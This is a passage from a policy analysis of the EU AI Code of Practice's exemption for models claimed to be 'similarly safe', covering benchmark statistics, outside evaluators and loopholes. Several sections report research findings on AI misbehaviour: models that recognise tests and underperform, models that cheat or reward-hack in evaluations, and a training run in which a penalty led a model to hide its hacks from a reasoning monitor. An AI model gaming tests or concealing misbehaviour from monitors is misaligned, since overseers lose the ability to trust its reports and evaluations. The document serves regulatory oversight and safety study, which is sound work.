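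METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on later evidence, including its own evaluations. Outside review can also prompt corrections. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model, and had received a revised version by 3 March.

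On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July. Signatories of the Code also set their own risk tiers, so they could benefit from a second opinion on whether a model has reached a given tier.

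METR had much greater access for the November work, but the public could see only part of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. This supports Cotra's concern about relying on judgements that others cannot check, though she still thinks outside groups have a valuable role and wants the evidence to be more transparent. Secrecy is less of a problem under the Code because the AI Office receives the company's own report without commercial redactions and can ask for more test samples.

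**Whether the exemption is justified**

Some large developers already use outside evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Meta did so even though it has refused to sign the Code. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". These examples show that companies can work with outsiders without unacceptable damage to their business. A duty is still useful, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement or leave out the model that most needs testing.

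Even so, outsiders may not need to test every model. If the large model is safe because its capabilities are limited, a weaker model with the same safeguards should be safe for the same reason, and more outside testing would probably add little. This argument is more convincing for biology than for loss of control. METR's doubts in October were about monitoring and detecting misalignment, and a low score on a capability test does not resolve them.

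The exemption is hardest to defend when no outsider has tested the reference model either. The Code allows this, since an older model may have qualified by age alone, and a newer one may have gone without outside tests because its developer found no qualified evaluators. In such cases the AI Office could reasonably encourage the company to have an outsider review its comparison. That would take much less time than a full evaluation, and METR found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's case through a similar review.

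## Whether benchmark comparisons can show equal safety

A company that claims similarly safe status relies heavily on benchmark scores, and no outsider has to check them. These scores can show convincingly that a small model is much less capable than a large one. They are weaker evidence when two models score about the same, and they may reveal little about how a model tends to behave.

### Why finding no difference is not finding equality

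The large model in the earlier example answered 62% of a set of virology questions correctly. Suppose the set has 400 questions and a new model answers 67% correctly. The company runs an ordinary significance test, finds that chance could explain the five-point gap, and reports no significant difference.

The company's arithmetic would be correct. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into a score. For 62% on 400 questions it is

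√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

The difference between two such scores includes the errors of both. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.4² + 2.4²) = 3.4 points. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error, or 6.7 points here, so a five-point gain would not count as significant.

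But the same results are compatible with anything from a drop of about two points to a rise of nearly 12. If the new model really were five points better, a test of this size would miss the difference about two times in three. A smaller test would help the company even more, because on 100 questions even a 13-point gap could be indistinguishable from chance.

Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes the same problem in medicine, where a trial may find no significant difference between two treatments because it had too few patients. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, provides an example from AI. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, refused 87% of a set of 35 harmful requests before Kaplan fine-tuned it on correct medical advice, and 79% afterward. The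 drop may be a real loss of safety, but with so few requests Kaplan could not distinguish it from noise. The set could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

### Non-inferiority testing

Medical researchers deal with this problem through non-inferiority trials. They decide in advance how much worse a new treatment may be than the standard one, then test whether the true difference is smaller than that. For AI models, the company would fix the largest increase in dangerous capability it could tolerate. The new model passes if

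measured increase + 1.645 × standard error < largest tolerable increase.

The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly passing a model to 5% if its true increase is exactly at the limit. Noise in the test now makes the condition harder for the company to meet, because it increases the standard error.

Suppose the company will tolerate an increase of three points. With a standard error of 3.4 points, the new model has to score about 59.4% or less to pass. A model that tied with the reference at 62% would fail, because the true increase could be as much as 5.6 points. This test is one way to apply the Code's requirement for a "sufficiently wide" safety margin.

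The small model in the earlier example scored 49% on virology with its new tool. Even this crude test would show with 95% confidence that its true score is at least seven points below the large model's. Chance variation in scores is therefore seldom a serious problem when a company compares a much weaker model with its flagship. It matters far more when a new model is supposed to match the flagship at a lower price.

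The company still has to justify the three-point limit. Axelsson says researchers should base the limit on what would matter in practice and explain their choice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, used two points as the smallest difference that might plausibly affect a decision to release a model, and also tried one, three and five. Kaplan used five points as a reference. Nobody has shown how many extra points on a virology test would make an attack materially easier, and the answer probably depends on which questions the model newly gets right.

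A company could instead report the smallest limit its data supports, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what models can report about their own computation. If the models tied on 400 questions, the company would tell the AI Office that it could rule out an increase of more than 5.6 points. The AI Office could then judge whether that was good enough, and the company could not improve how the result looked by choosing a generous limit after seeing the scores.

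A non-inferiority test also needs a trustworthy standard. Axelsson argues that researchers learn little from comparing two treatments when neither has much evidence behind it. Similarly, if a reference model qualifies by age alone, without a full assessment, showing that a new model is no more dangerous does not show that either is safe.

### How to make the comparison more precise

The easiest improvement is to give both models the same questions and compare their answers question by question. If the models tend to fail the same questions, an unusually easy or difficult set raises or lowers both scores by similar amounts, so much of the error cancels out in the difference between them.

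The company should also run each question several times, because a model may answer correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when researchers compare models question by question, this run-to-run variation is usually larger than the error from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring around 50% would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in a simple comparison. Comparing them question by question reduces this to eight points, and averaging over repeated runs as well reduces it to between two and four.

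The virology example shows what these improvements could do for a company with a three-point limit. The calculation assumes that the models' single-run scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, and that run-to-run variation accounts for 40% of the variance in each model's scores.

| Test | Standard error of the difference | Highest score at which the new model passes |
|---|---|---|
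| 400 questions, scores treated as independent | 3.4 points | 59.4% |
| 400 paired questions, one run each | 2.4 points | 61.0% |
| 400 paired questions, ten runs each | 1.3 points | 62.9% |
| 1,600 paired questions, ten runs each | 0.6 points | 63.9% |

The new model could pass the better tests with a score slightly higher than the reference model's 62%. The Code might not allow that, because its exceptions for higher scores are narrow. A precise test should make the company more confident that a small increase is in fact small, but the company still has to explain why the increase does not matter.

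Running a test more times cannot make up for a poor selection of questions. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, under favourable assumptions about noise. On the same assumptions, a non-inferiority test with a three-point limit would need fewer, about 760, because it only has to rule out a difference in one direction. Even 760 questions would be a lot of work to produce if virologists had to write each one.

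Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. In one reading test with many questions about the same passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple estimate. Four hundred virology questions about 40 experiments could have a similar problem.

Even a good benchmark will sometimes give the less capable model a higher score. The Code requires the new model to score no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark. Suppose a company compares two equally capable models on four benchmarks. The new model has roughly an even chance of scoring higher on each, so it will score higher on at least one about 15 times in 16. Without some allowance for error, few equally safe models would qualify.

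### When both models score near the maximum

A benchmark is saturated when models answer nearly every question correctly. Suppose the reference model and the new model both score 97% on 400 questions, and most of the remaining 3% have faulty answer keys. The new model may be far more capable, but the test has no harder questions that would reveal the difference.

Scores near the maximum also vary less, which makes the problem worse. The standard error of the difference is now only 1.2 points, even without pairing, so a tie easily passes a non-inferiority test with a three-point limit. The result is precise, but it shows only that the two models are equally good at questions that are too easy for both. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of medical studies, calls a test's inability to detect real differences a lack of "assay sensitivity". Adding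 more questions of the same difficulty does not fix this.

Small differences between scores near the maximum can also matter more than they appear to. Suppose an attack has 40 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the attack in 13% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it in 45%. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can often notice and correct mistakes, but a company should not assume that a three-point difference means the same thing at 95% as at 60%.

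A company using Cybench or the Virology Capabilities Test should first check how close the reference model's score is to the maximum. If it is close, the company needs to run both models on harder tasks. Low scores on hard tasks are more informative than high scores on easy ones, because they at least suggest that neither model can yet do the harder work under the test conditions.

The Code does not specify whether a saturated benchmark still counts as state of the art, but the AI Office would have good reason to decide that it does not.

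### Weak elicitation

A test measures what a model does with particular prompts, tools and computing power. If the testers fail to draw out the model's full abilities, the company may mistake a capable model for a weak one.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows how much a model's scores can depend on its scaffolding, the software that organises its work. The study tested whether scores stayed within two points under different scaffolding, and could confirm this in only four of 12 comparisons. On BBQ, a test of social bias, having the model alternate between reasoning and acting changed the score by 0.2 points. But dividing the work among several agents changed it by 7.6 points, and splitting the task into parts and combining the results changed it by 8.3.

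These tests show that a company could create or hide a substantial difference between two models by testing them with different software. They measured safety-related behaviour rather than hacking or biology, so they do not show how much a dangerous-capability score would rise with better elicitation.

Using the same setup for both models is necessary but may not be enough. The reference model may have been on sale for a year before the comparison, and its developer may have learned from users which prompts and tools work best. The new model may respond better to different prompts that nobody has tried yet. The same testing effort could then reveal nearly all of the reference model's abilities but much less of the new model's.

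Benchmark comparisons can also depend on how much computing power models use while they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that increasing this computing power has brought particularly large gains on complex reasoning tasks. Two models may score the same when given little computing power, but one may improve much more than the other when given more.

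An inflated score for the reference model is also dangerous, because it makes it easier for a more capable new model to qualify. Suppose the reference model cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, and scores 70% on a hacking test when it could solve only 60% of the tasks without cheating. A new model that solves 68% without cheating would appear less capable, although it is better at hacking. If the new model cheated instead, its own inflated score would make it harder to qualify.

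### Models that recognise tests

Better prompts may not help if a model underperforms because it recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could leave dangerous capabilities undetected before release. In its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

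If the reference model underperforms in testing, it is harder for the new model to qualify, but if the new model underperforms, it may qualify when it should not. Research summarised by Kaplan found that larger models are better at recognising tests. Comparing a small new model with a large reference model may therefore give a company some protection against a model wrongly qualifying, while comparing a new flagship with an older, weaker model could increase that risk.

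Several experiments support this concern. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This suggests a way to check for the problem, but only testers with access to the model's internals could use it.

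Kaplan also describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. It then showed misaligned behavior on six evaluations, including tests for sabotage. After further safety training with chat-style prompts, it looked aligned on chat tests but still behaved badly when it worked as an agent. A company that compared two models only on chat questions could miss such a difference, whether or not the model could detect that it was being tested.

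More reassuringly, Kaplan reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) found little change in reasoning models' behaviour when the models wrote that they were being tested. Kaplan's own questions that looked most like tests showed no less change after harmful training than the others did. So test awareness does not make every benchmark worthless. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and a company cannot assume that its new model reacts to tests the same way as its reference model.

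### Fine-tuning that changes behaviour

A model can also become more dangerous without becoming more capable. Kaplan tested this by fine-tuning versions of Qwen3.5-9B on the same 6,000 medical questions, varying only the share of subtly harmful answers.

Kaplan then tested the versions on unrelated subjects. One set of 180 prompts (30 questions, each in six wordings) checked whether the model declined chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. Each version answered every prompt twice, and another model classified the answers. Kaplan ran the tests with Qwen's step-by-step reasoning on and off. The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with the version trained only on correct advice:

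| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers looked almost the same as the version trained only on correct ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −3.2 to +1.4 points, so the harmful version would have passed a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. With reasoning off, the same version gave 30 points fewer aligned answers. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of a separate set of medical questions, compared with 2% with reasoning on.

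This is a more serious problem than a test with too few questions. The comparison with reasoning on was precise, but a company could have followed every statistical rule and still reached the wrong conclusion about a cheaper mode with reasoning off. Kaplan recommends testing safety in both modes.

These experiments measured behaviour rather than skill, and they used small models that Kaplan had deliberately trained to behave badly. But training on bad medical advice has no obvious way to improve a model's hacking or virology skills, so there is little reason to expect tests of those skills to detect the change in behaviour. With reasoning on, the version trained entirely on harmful advice refused 62% of harmful requests, compared with 79% for the version trained on correct advice. A model that refuses less often can give an attacker more help even if it knows no more than before.

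Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by Dickson, who fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% before the fine-tuning. On 400 questions, that nearly tenfold increase would typically mean three bad answers instead of none. If the old and new models were equally likely to give bad answers, and gave three between them, all three would come from the new model one time in eight. A company worried about an agent that very occasionally escapes its restrictions would therefore need many more trials, or tests designed to provoke the behaviour.

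### The misapplied penalty in Google's training run

Training can change a model's behaviour by accident. In one training run during Gemini 4 Argon's development, Google mistakenly let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this example to explain why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

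This was not the training of Argon itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report as saying that the run was small and "not part of any production model". Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

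Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the rise in suspicious solutions. The hacks it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. A company that counted only the mentioned hacks would conclude that the model had become slightly more honest, although hacking had increased by about a quarter.

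In a comparable run without the penalty on the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks. According to Kaplan, Baker and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2025. When they penalised a model for bad behaviour that a monitor had spotted in its reasoning, it learned to misbehave while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

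Under the Code, the penalty would be a difference between how the new model and the reference model were trained, and it could increase the risk of losing control. But the company would have to know it had made the mistake. If it did not, it might compare the two models' written reasoning, find fewer signs of cheating in the new one, and treat that as evidence that the new model was safer.

Training can improve behaviour too. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A new model could therefore be safer than its reference model in this respect, even if its capability scores are similar or higher. The company still needs to measure cheating directly, preferably by examining what the model did rather than what it wrote about its actions.

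### What the Code's other conditions add

The Code's other conditions, on risk scenarios, known differences and a safety margin, deal with some of these problems better than others.

The safety margin can account for chance errors if the company applies it through something like a non-inferiority test. The company can estimate the standard error from its own data and show the AI Office how large an increase it has ruled out. The Code does not require this method, so the AI Office would have to ask for the figures if the company reported only that it found no significant difference.

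The company should also be able to manage saturation by using scenario analysis to identify harmful tasks that the benchmark does not cover. If it cannot find a test hard enough to distinguish the models, it should not treat their equal scores as proof of equal capability.

Elicitation is harder to deal with. The Code requires testers to minimise the risk of drawing out too little of a model's ability, for example by adjusting its tools and computing power or by fine-tuning it, and to guard against deliberate underperformance by the model. Even under these demanding standards, a company that has failed to find a better prompt does not know how many points it would have added to the model's score. The company can base a safety margin on past improvements, as the one in the earlier cyber example did by adding ten points, but the next improvement may be larger.

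The check for known differences is the most useful protection against changes in behaviour because it expressly covers propensities and safeguards. A company that has fine-tuned its new model differently from the reference model knows about that difference. After the experiments described by Kaplan, it can hardly argue that an effect on unrelated behaviour was unforeseeable. It should therefore compare how often the two models refuse harmful requests, cheat and resist oversight, in every mode it plans to sell.

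But some differences will remain unknown because nobody has yet invented a test for them. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark did not exist. Even with a safety margin on virology scores, a company using such a model as a reference could in good faith have missed a characteristic that affects how far the model's written reasoning can be trusted.

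Developers can look for some hidden changes in a model's internal activations. Kaplan used a published method to measure how far these had moved in directions associated with particular traits. The shift grew steadily with the share of harmful training, even where the answers given with reasoning on hardly changed. The method is not yet a test of whether a model is safe, and Kaplan tried it on only two small models. But a signatory that developed both models has the access needed to compare them this way, and an unexplained shift would be a good reason to run a full assessment of loss of control before claiming that the new model is similarly safe.

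## Possible loopholes and the safeguards against them

A company that claims similarly safe status chooses the reference model, runs the tests and decides whether the new model passes. Five features of the rules could help it claim or keep the status for a model that should not have it. Critics have published the objections that companies apply standards they set themselves and that the public will see too little. The other three objections, about old reference models, chains of comparisons and the six-month grace period, follow from the wording of the Code.

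### Old models that nobody assessed under the Code

A model that was on the EU market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment or a Model Report. This rule probably exists because no model had completed the new process when the Commission published the Code, so companies would at first have had nothing to compare with. But the rule has no end date, so a company could still use a model from early 2025 as its reference in 2030.

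Developers' safety work before the Code was patchy. Campos complained in August 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card (a public document on a model's tests and risks), and that it was unclear whether the company had evaluated the model before release. Companies also chose which risks to test for, and some left out persuasion or hacking. An old model could therefore become the reference model for harmful manipulation even if its developer never tested it for that risk.

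Better testing software can also weaken the comparison by raising the old model's score. Suppose an old model succeeded in 24% of simulated break-ins in early 2025, and in 36% when its developer retests it in 2027 with better agent software. A new model that scores 35% then passes the comparison, although nobody has judged whether 36% is acceptable.

The retest can also disqualify the old model as a reference. In the earlier example, the company's Framework puts a model in a stricter cyber tier once its score plus a ten-point margin reaches 50%. If the old model scores 42% on the retest, it has reached that tier. If the model lacks the safeguards required for that tier, the company has reasonable grounds to doubt that the model's risks are acceptable, and so cannot use it as a reference for hacking.

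The AI Office can also ask what tests support the company's claim that the old model is a valid reference. Two years of public use without serious harm would be some evidence, but the AI Office could not learn much from it about rare or well-hidden misuse.

The loophole should shrink in August 2027, when developers have to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. A signatory that still sells such a model will have to assess it properly by then. Retired models won't need this assessment, because the Code's condition concerns only when the model reached the market.

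The loophole is real, but it is of little use for a new flagship model, which would outscore any model from mid-2025. It mainly helps companies that sell small or cheap models about as capable as the flagships of mid-2025.

### Chains of comparisons

A company might fully assess a large model, release a small model as similarly safe to it, and later want to use the small model as the reference for a new coding model. Appendix 2.1 allows this only if the small model has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". The Code does not specify whether a model that skipped outside evaluation meets this condition.

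The company has a decent argument that the small model went through the full process. Measure 1.2 requires this of every model before release, with no exception for similarly safe ones, so if the small model is lawfully on sale, it must have gone through the process. The Code excused the company from using outside evaluators, so the company did not skip a required step by leaving them out.

The end of Appendix 2.2 supports the opposing view, that the small model cannot be a reference until outsiders have evaluated it. If the large model stops being a valid reference, the company may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts of the full" process for the small model. If the small model had already been through the full process, there would be no such parts left to complete.

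The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a method for choosing between the two readings, although it covers a different part of the Code: Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies general principles of EU law such as proportionality and *effet utile* (the idea that an interpretation should leave a rule with some practical effect).

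Applied to chains, the method favours the strict reading:

- The ordinary meaning of "completed" fits either reading.
- The surrounding text, at the end of Appendix 2.2, favours the strict one.
- So does the Code's purpose, to which recital (i) gives particular weight because AI develops so quickly.
- *Effet utile* also counts against chains, since a company could otherwise assess one model fully and never do so again for its successors.
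- Proportionality is the best argument for allowing them, because the Code tells companies that they need not repeat assessments that are still sound.

But the strict reading would cause little repetition, because the company can compare the coding model directly with the large one. If the coding model passes, the company doesn't need a chain. A chain is mostly useful to a company whose new model would fail the direct comparison.

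The danger is that small increases add up. Suppose the large model succeeds in 34% of simulated break-ins, and each new model scores 1.5 points more than the one before. On a reasonably precise test, the company might call each increase negligible. After eight steps, the score has risen by 8 × 1.5 = 12 points:

| Model | Break-in score | Increase over its own reference | Increase over the large model | Score plus ten-point margin |
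|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 34.0% | – | – | 44.0% |
| Successor 1 | 35.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 45.5% |
| Successor 2 | 37.0% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 47.0% |
| Successor 3 | 38.5% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 48.5% |
| Successor 4 | 40.0% | 1.5 | 6.0 | 50.0% |
| Successor 5 | 41.5% | 1.5 | 7.5 | 51.5% |
| Successor 6 | 43.0% | 1.5 | 9.0 | 53.0% |
| Successor 7 | 44.5% | 1.5 | 10.5 | 54.5% |
| Successor 8 | 46.0% | 1.5 | 12.0 | 56.0% |

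The last model breaks in about a third more often than the large model, although no single comparison showed an increase of more than 1.5 points. The increases add up because developers try to make each model better than the last, whereas random differences would tend to cancel out. A company allowed to choose among several earlier models can also pick the highest-scoring one.

Medical statisticians call a similar drift "biocreep". If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the previous one, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that hardly works. A strict statistical test at every step does not prevent this, because the test allows any change smaller than the limit.

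The Code's catch-all condition for the new model does not prevent risk from building up along a chain of models either. The new model must not be materially riskier than its reference, but in a chain each increase over the reference is small. The condition for the reference model is more useful, since it requires that model's own risks to be acceptable, regardless of the models before it.

The company also has to make this judgement before releasing each new model, even if the model qualifies as similarly safe. In the example, successor 4 reaches the 50% line, so the company has to add the filters and vetted access that the tier requires. Fixed tiers would therefore catch the drift after four steps, provided the company has set the line sensibly. They offer less protection against harmful manipulation because good benchmarks for it are scarce.

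The AI Office should reject chains, and the end of Appendix 2.2 gives it good grounds to. A company that wants to use its small model as a reference can have outsiders evaluate that model first.

### Companies that judge their own models

The comparison depends on words such as "minor", "negligible", "material" and "relevant". The Code's glossary defines none of them, so each company has to decide what they mean.

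The Code does not expressly forbid a company from using the exceptions for measurement error and for minor gains at the same time. For example, if the reference model answers 62% of a set of virology questions correctly and the new model answers 65%, the company could attribute 1.5 points of the difference to measurement error and call the other 1.5 a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk. The company might also run six benchmarks, find that the new model scores higher on two, and decide that those two were not relevant.

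Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, makes this objection more generally and argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers still partly decide what compliance and safety mean. Providers also take positions on which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody holds them accountable for these choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

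GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, which makes the results hard to compare. Evaluations have also concentrated on ordinary public releases, with less consistent coverage of trusted access programmes, in which approved users get a different version of the model. A provider might therefore show that its public version is similarly safe without adequately assessing the version for approved biologists.

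Because companies differ, the AI Office cannot easily tell whether one company would call "material" what another calls "negligible". The same three-point increase may pass at one company and lead to a full assessment at another.

The Code restricts these choices more than the undefined words suggest. The company must "appropriately" allow for uncertainty, and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A margin chosen because it let the model pass would not meet that definition. The glossary also lists large enough samples and statistical power (a test's ability to detect a real difference) as ways to show that an evaluation is sound. A company that found "no significant difference" on 100 questions would struggle to show either.

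Dropping the two benchmarks on which the new model outscores its reference model would probably break another rule. The Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. These results are clearly relevant, even if the company has a good reason to leave them out of the comparison.

Signatories must justify the comparison in the Model Report and describe how they decided to go ahead with the model. Measure 10.1 also requires them to keep records of key decisions in their risk assessment and show these to the AI Office on request. Martino Lena's complaint that providers do not have to disclose these choices as decisions is therefore too strong for signatories. But the AI Office has to know which records to ask for, and the public cannot request them.

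Campos thinks the structure of the Code makes it harder to game. Each detailed measure serves a broader commitment, such as keeping risks acceptable, so a company gains less by satisfying a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. This is a good safeguard against a company that openly exploits the wording, but it helps less when a company sincerely believes a three-point increase is harmless, because the company and the AI Office would then disagree about the facts rather than the purpose.

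Self-assessment is the most serious of the five problems because it affects every comparison. The AI Office can correct a bad judgement only after noticing it, and the model will usually be on sale by then.

### Claims that the public cannot check

A signatory does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model, and the AI Office treats the report itself as confidential. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* mentioned the exemption within weeks of the Code's publication, but companies do not have to announce that they have used it.

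If a company releases a model without a summary, outsiders cannot tell why. The model may be similarly safe to another, the company may have decided that a summary was not necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, or it may have broken the rules. Researchers who suspect a bad comparison do not know which reference model the company used or which risks its claim covers.

Publishing a summary would not solve the whole problem, because a company could publish a lawful summary that does not let anyone check its claim. The Code requires only high-level descriptions and lets companies remove sensitive commercial information. Campos expected companies to leave out their risk estimates because such figures are bad publicity, and was unsure whether the summaries would include outside evaluators' reports.

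Outsiders can still do some checking by running public benchmarks on two models that are both on sale, and a large gap in hacking skill would be hard to hide. But researchers with ordinary accounts cannot test the unfiltered versions.

A company's Framework may also help. METR's (2025) template for these documents has a separate section on similarly safe models. If a company included such a section and kept it in the public summary, readers would at least learn what margins the company uses and which benchmarks it considers relevant.

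The other safeguards do less to solve this problem than they do for the other four. The exemption from publishing is explicit, so the AI Office cannot remove it by interpreting the Code according to its purpose. A short public notice would fix most of the problem. It could state that a model is similarly safe to a named version of another model, and for which risks, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Companies could publish one voluntarily.

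### Six months after a reference fails

When a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Without this period, bad news about a reference model could immediately put several dependent models in breach, and the company would have a strong reason to deny the news.

A company could abuse the six-month period in two ways. It could retire the dependent model after five months and never have to do the missing work, even though people used the model throughout. It could also find a new reference model shortly before the deadline. If that reference failed too, the company would seem to get another six months, and the text sets no limit on how often this can happen.

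The delay could grow if each successor used the previous one as its reference. Suppose the large model in the table fails, and the company takes the whole six months to conclude that successor 1 is not safe either. Successor 2 would lose its reference only then, and would get six months of its own. On the most literal reading, successor 8 could keep its reduced duties for 8 × 6 = 48 months.

That result is absurd, and the Code's catch-all conditions should prevent it. If the company learns that the large model gives dangerous help with pathogens, it has reason to suspect every model it has declared similar, so it could not wait for the similarity claims to fail one by one.

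The six months also do not suspend the duty to keep risks acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, a company must act if a risk is unacceptable or if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become so. So if the large model fails because of a jailbreak that also works on the small one, the company must deal with it at once.

The loophole is therefore small as long as the company investigates properly. However, the company goes without an outside opinion for six months, and that opinion matters most when the company has just turned out to be wrong about the reference model. The AI Office could reasonably ask such a company to bring in evaluators sooner.

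### How far the safeguards reach

Interpreting the Code by its purpose works best where the wording allows more than one reading, as it does for chains and for "negligible" increases. It can hardly turn six months into six weeks or add a full assessment to the conditions for an old model. For those rules, the better safeguard is that the Commission can still find a breach of Article 55 even if a company has followed the Code exactly.

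The AI Office can test the written justification using the Commission's enforcement powers, which Martino Lena traces to Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. It already used one of these powers in August, when it sent its requests for information.

A comparison should be easier to check than a full assessment because the benchmarks are light-weight. The AI Office could run the same tests on both models and see whether it gets the same scores as the company. The Code helps because one way a company can show its results are reproducible is to give the AI Office its test data, code and setup.

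Campos praised the random samples in each Model Report, at least five per evaluation, as a light way to catch companies that manipulate their tests. When asked how anyone would know the samples were random, Campos said that a company could cheat, but would probably get caught at some point if it did so systematically. Five samples are too few to verify a score. If a company marked 5% of answers wrongly, five random samples would contain none of the errors 77% of the time. The AI Office would need about 60 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, so it should use its right to ask for more.

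Company staff may be the only people who know that someone left out an unfavourable benchmark. Campos says three of the four drafts of the Code dealt with whistleblowing, and considers its removal from the final text one of the Code's biggest failures. In the final Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is still that the company does not retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. The EU's general whistleblower law also continues to apply, but these protections are weaker than a specific commitment.

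All these safeguards depend on the duty to keep risks acceptable, because it is the only one that does not compare one model with another. A company could weaken even this duty by including a "marginal-risk" clause in its Framework, which would let it accept more risk if a competitor had already released a potentially unsafe model. The company's limit would then depend on its rivals' behaviour, and no fixed limit would stop a series of small increases in risk.

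On 17 July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that they should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A company also cannot use such a clause to claim similarly safe status by comparison with a dangerous rival model, because a reference model's own risks must be acceptable.

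### Guidance and revision of the Code

The AI Office can settle some of these questions without amending the Code. Under recital (i), signatories accept that the Safety and Security chapter must be interpreted in accordance with any guidance the AI Office issues on the Act. The Office could use brief guidance to rule out chains, give worked examples of a negligible increase, and confirm that a company cannot restart the six months by switching references.

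Official work on the Code has so far addressed these questions only indirectly. The Signatory Taskforce, in which signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code, spent part of its July meeting on how companies can learn about risks from the way people use their models. Such information could help a company discover that a reference model is less safe than it thought. Similarly safe models do not appear in CADE's account of the meeting.

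The AI Office has also held a workshop on what makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for another workshop asked for expert input on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, presumably evaluations by testers who work inside the developer. Clearer standards for evaluators would make full assessments more reliable, along with the reference models that depend on one, but would not help with reference models that qualified by age.

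The Commitment 8 study is probably the best example to follow for guidance on the comparison. It combines legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. A similar checklist for Appendix 2 could require the company to name the exact version of each model, list every benchmark it ran, give the uncertainty in each score, and state how the new model compares with the last one that was fully assessed. That last item would be enough to reveal a chain of models, each compared only with the one before it.

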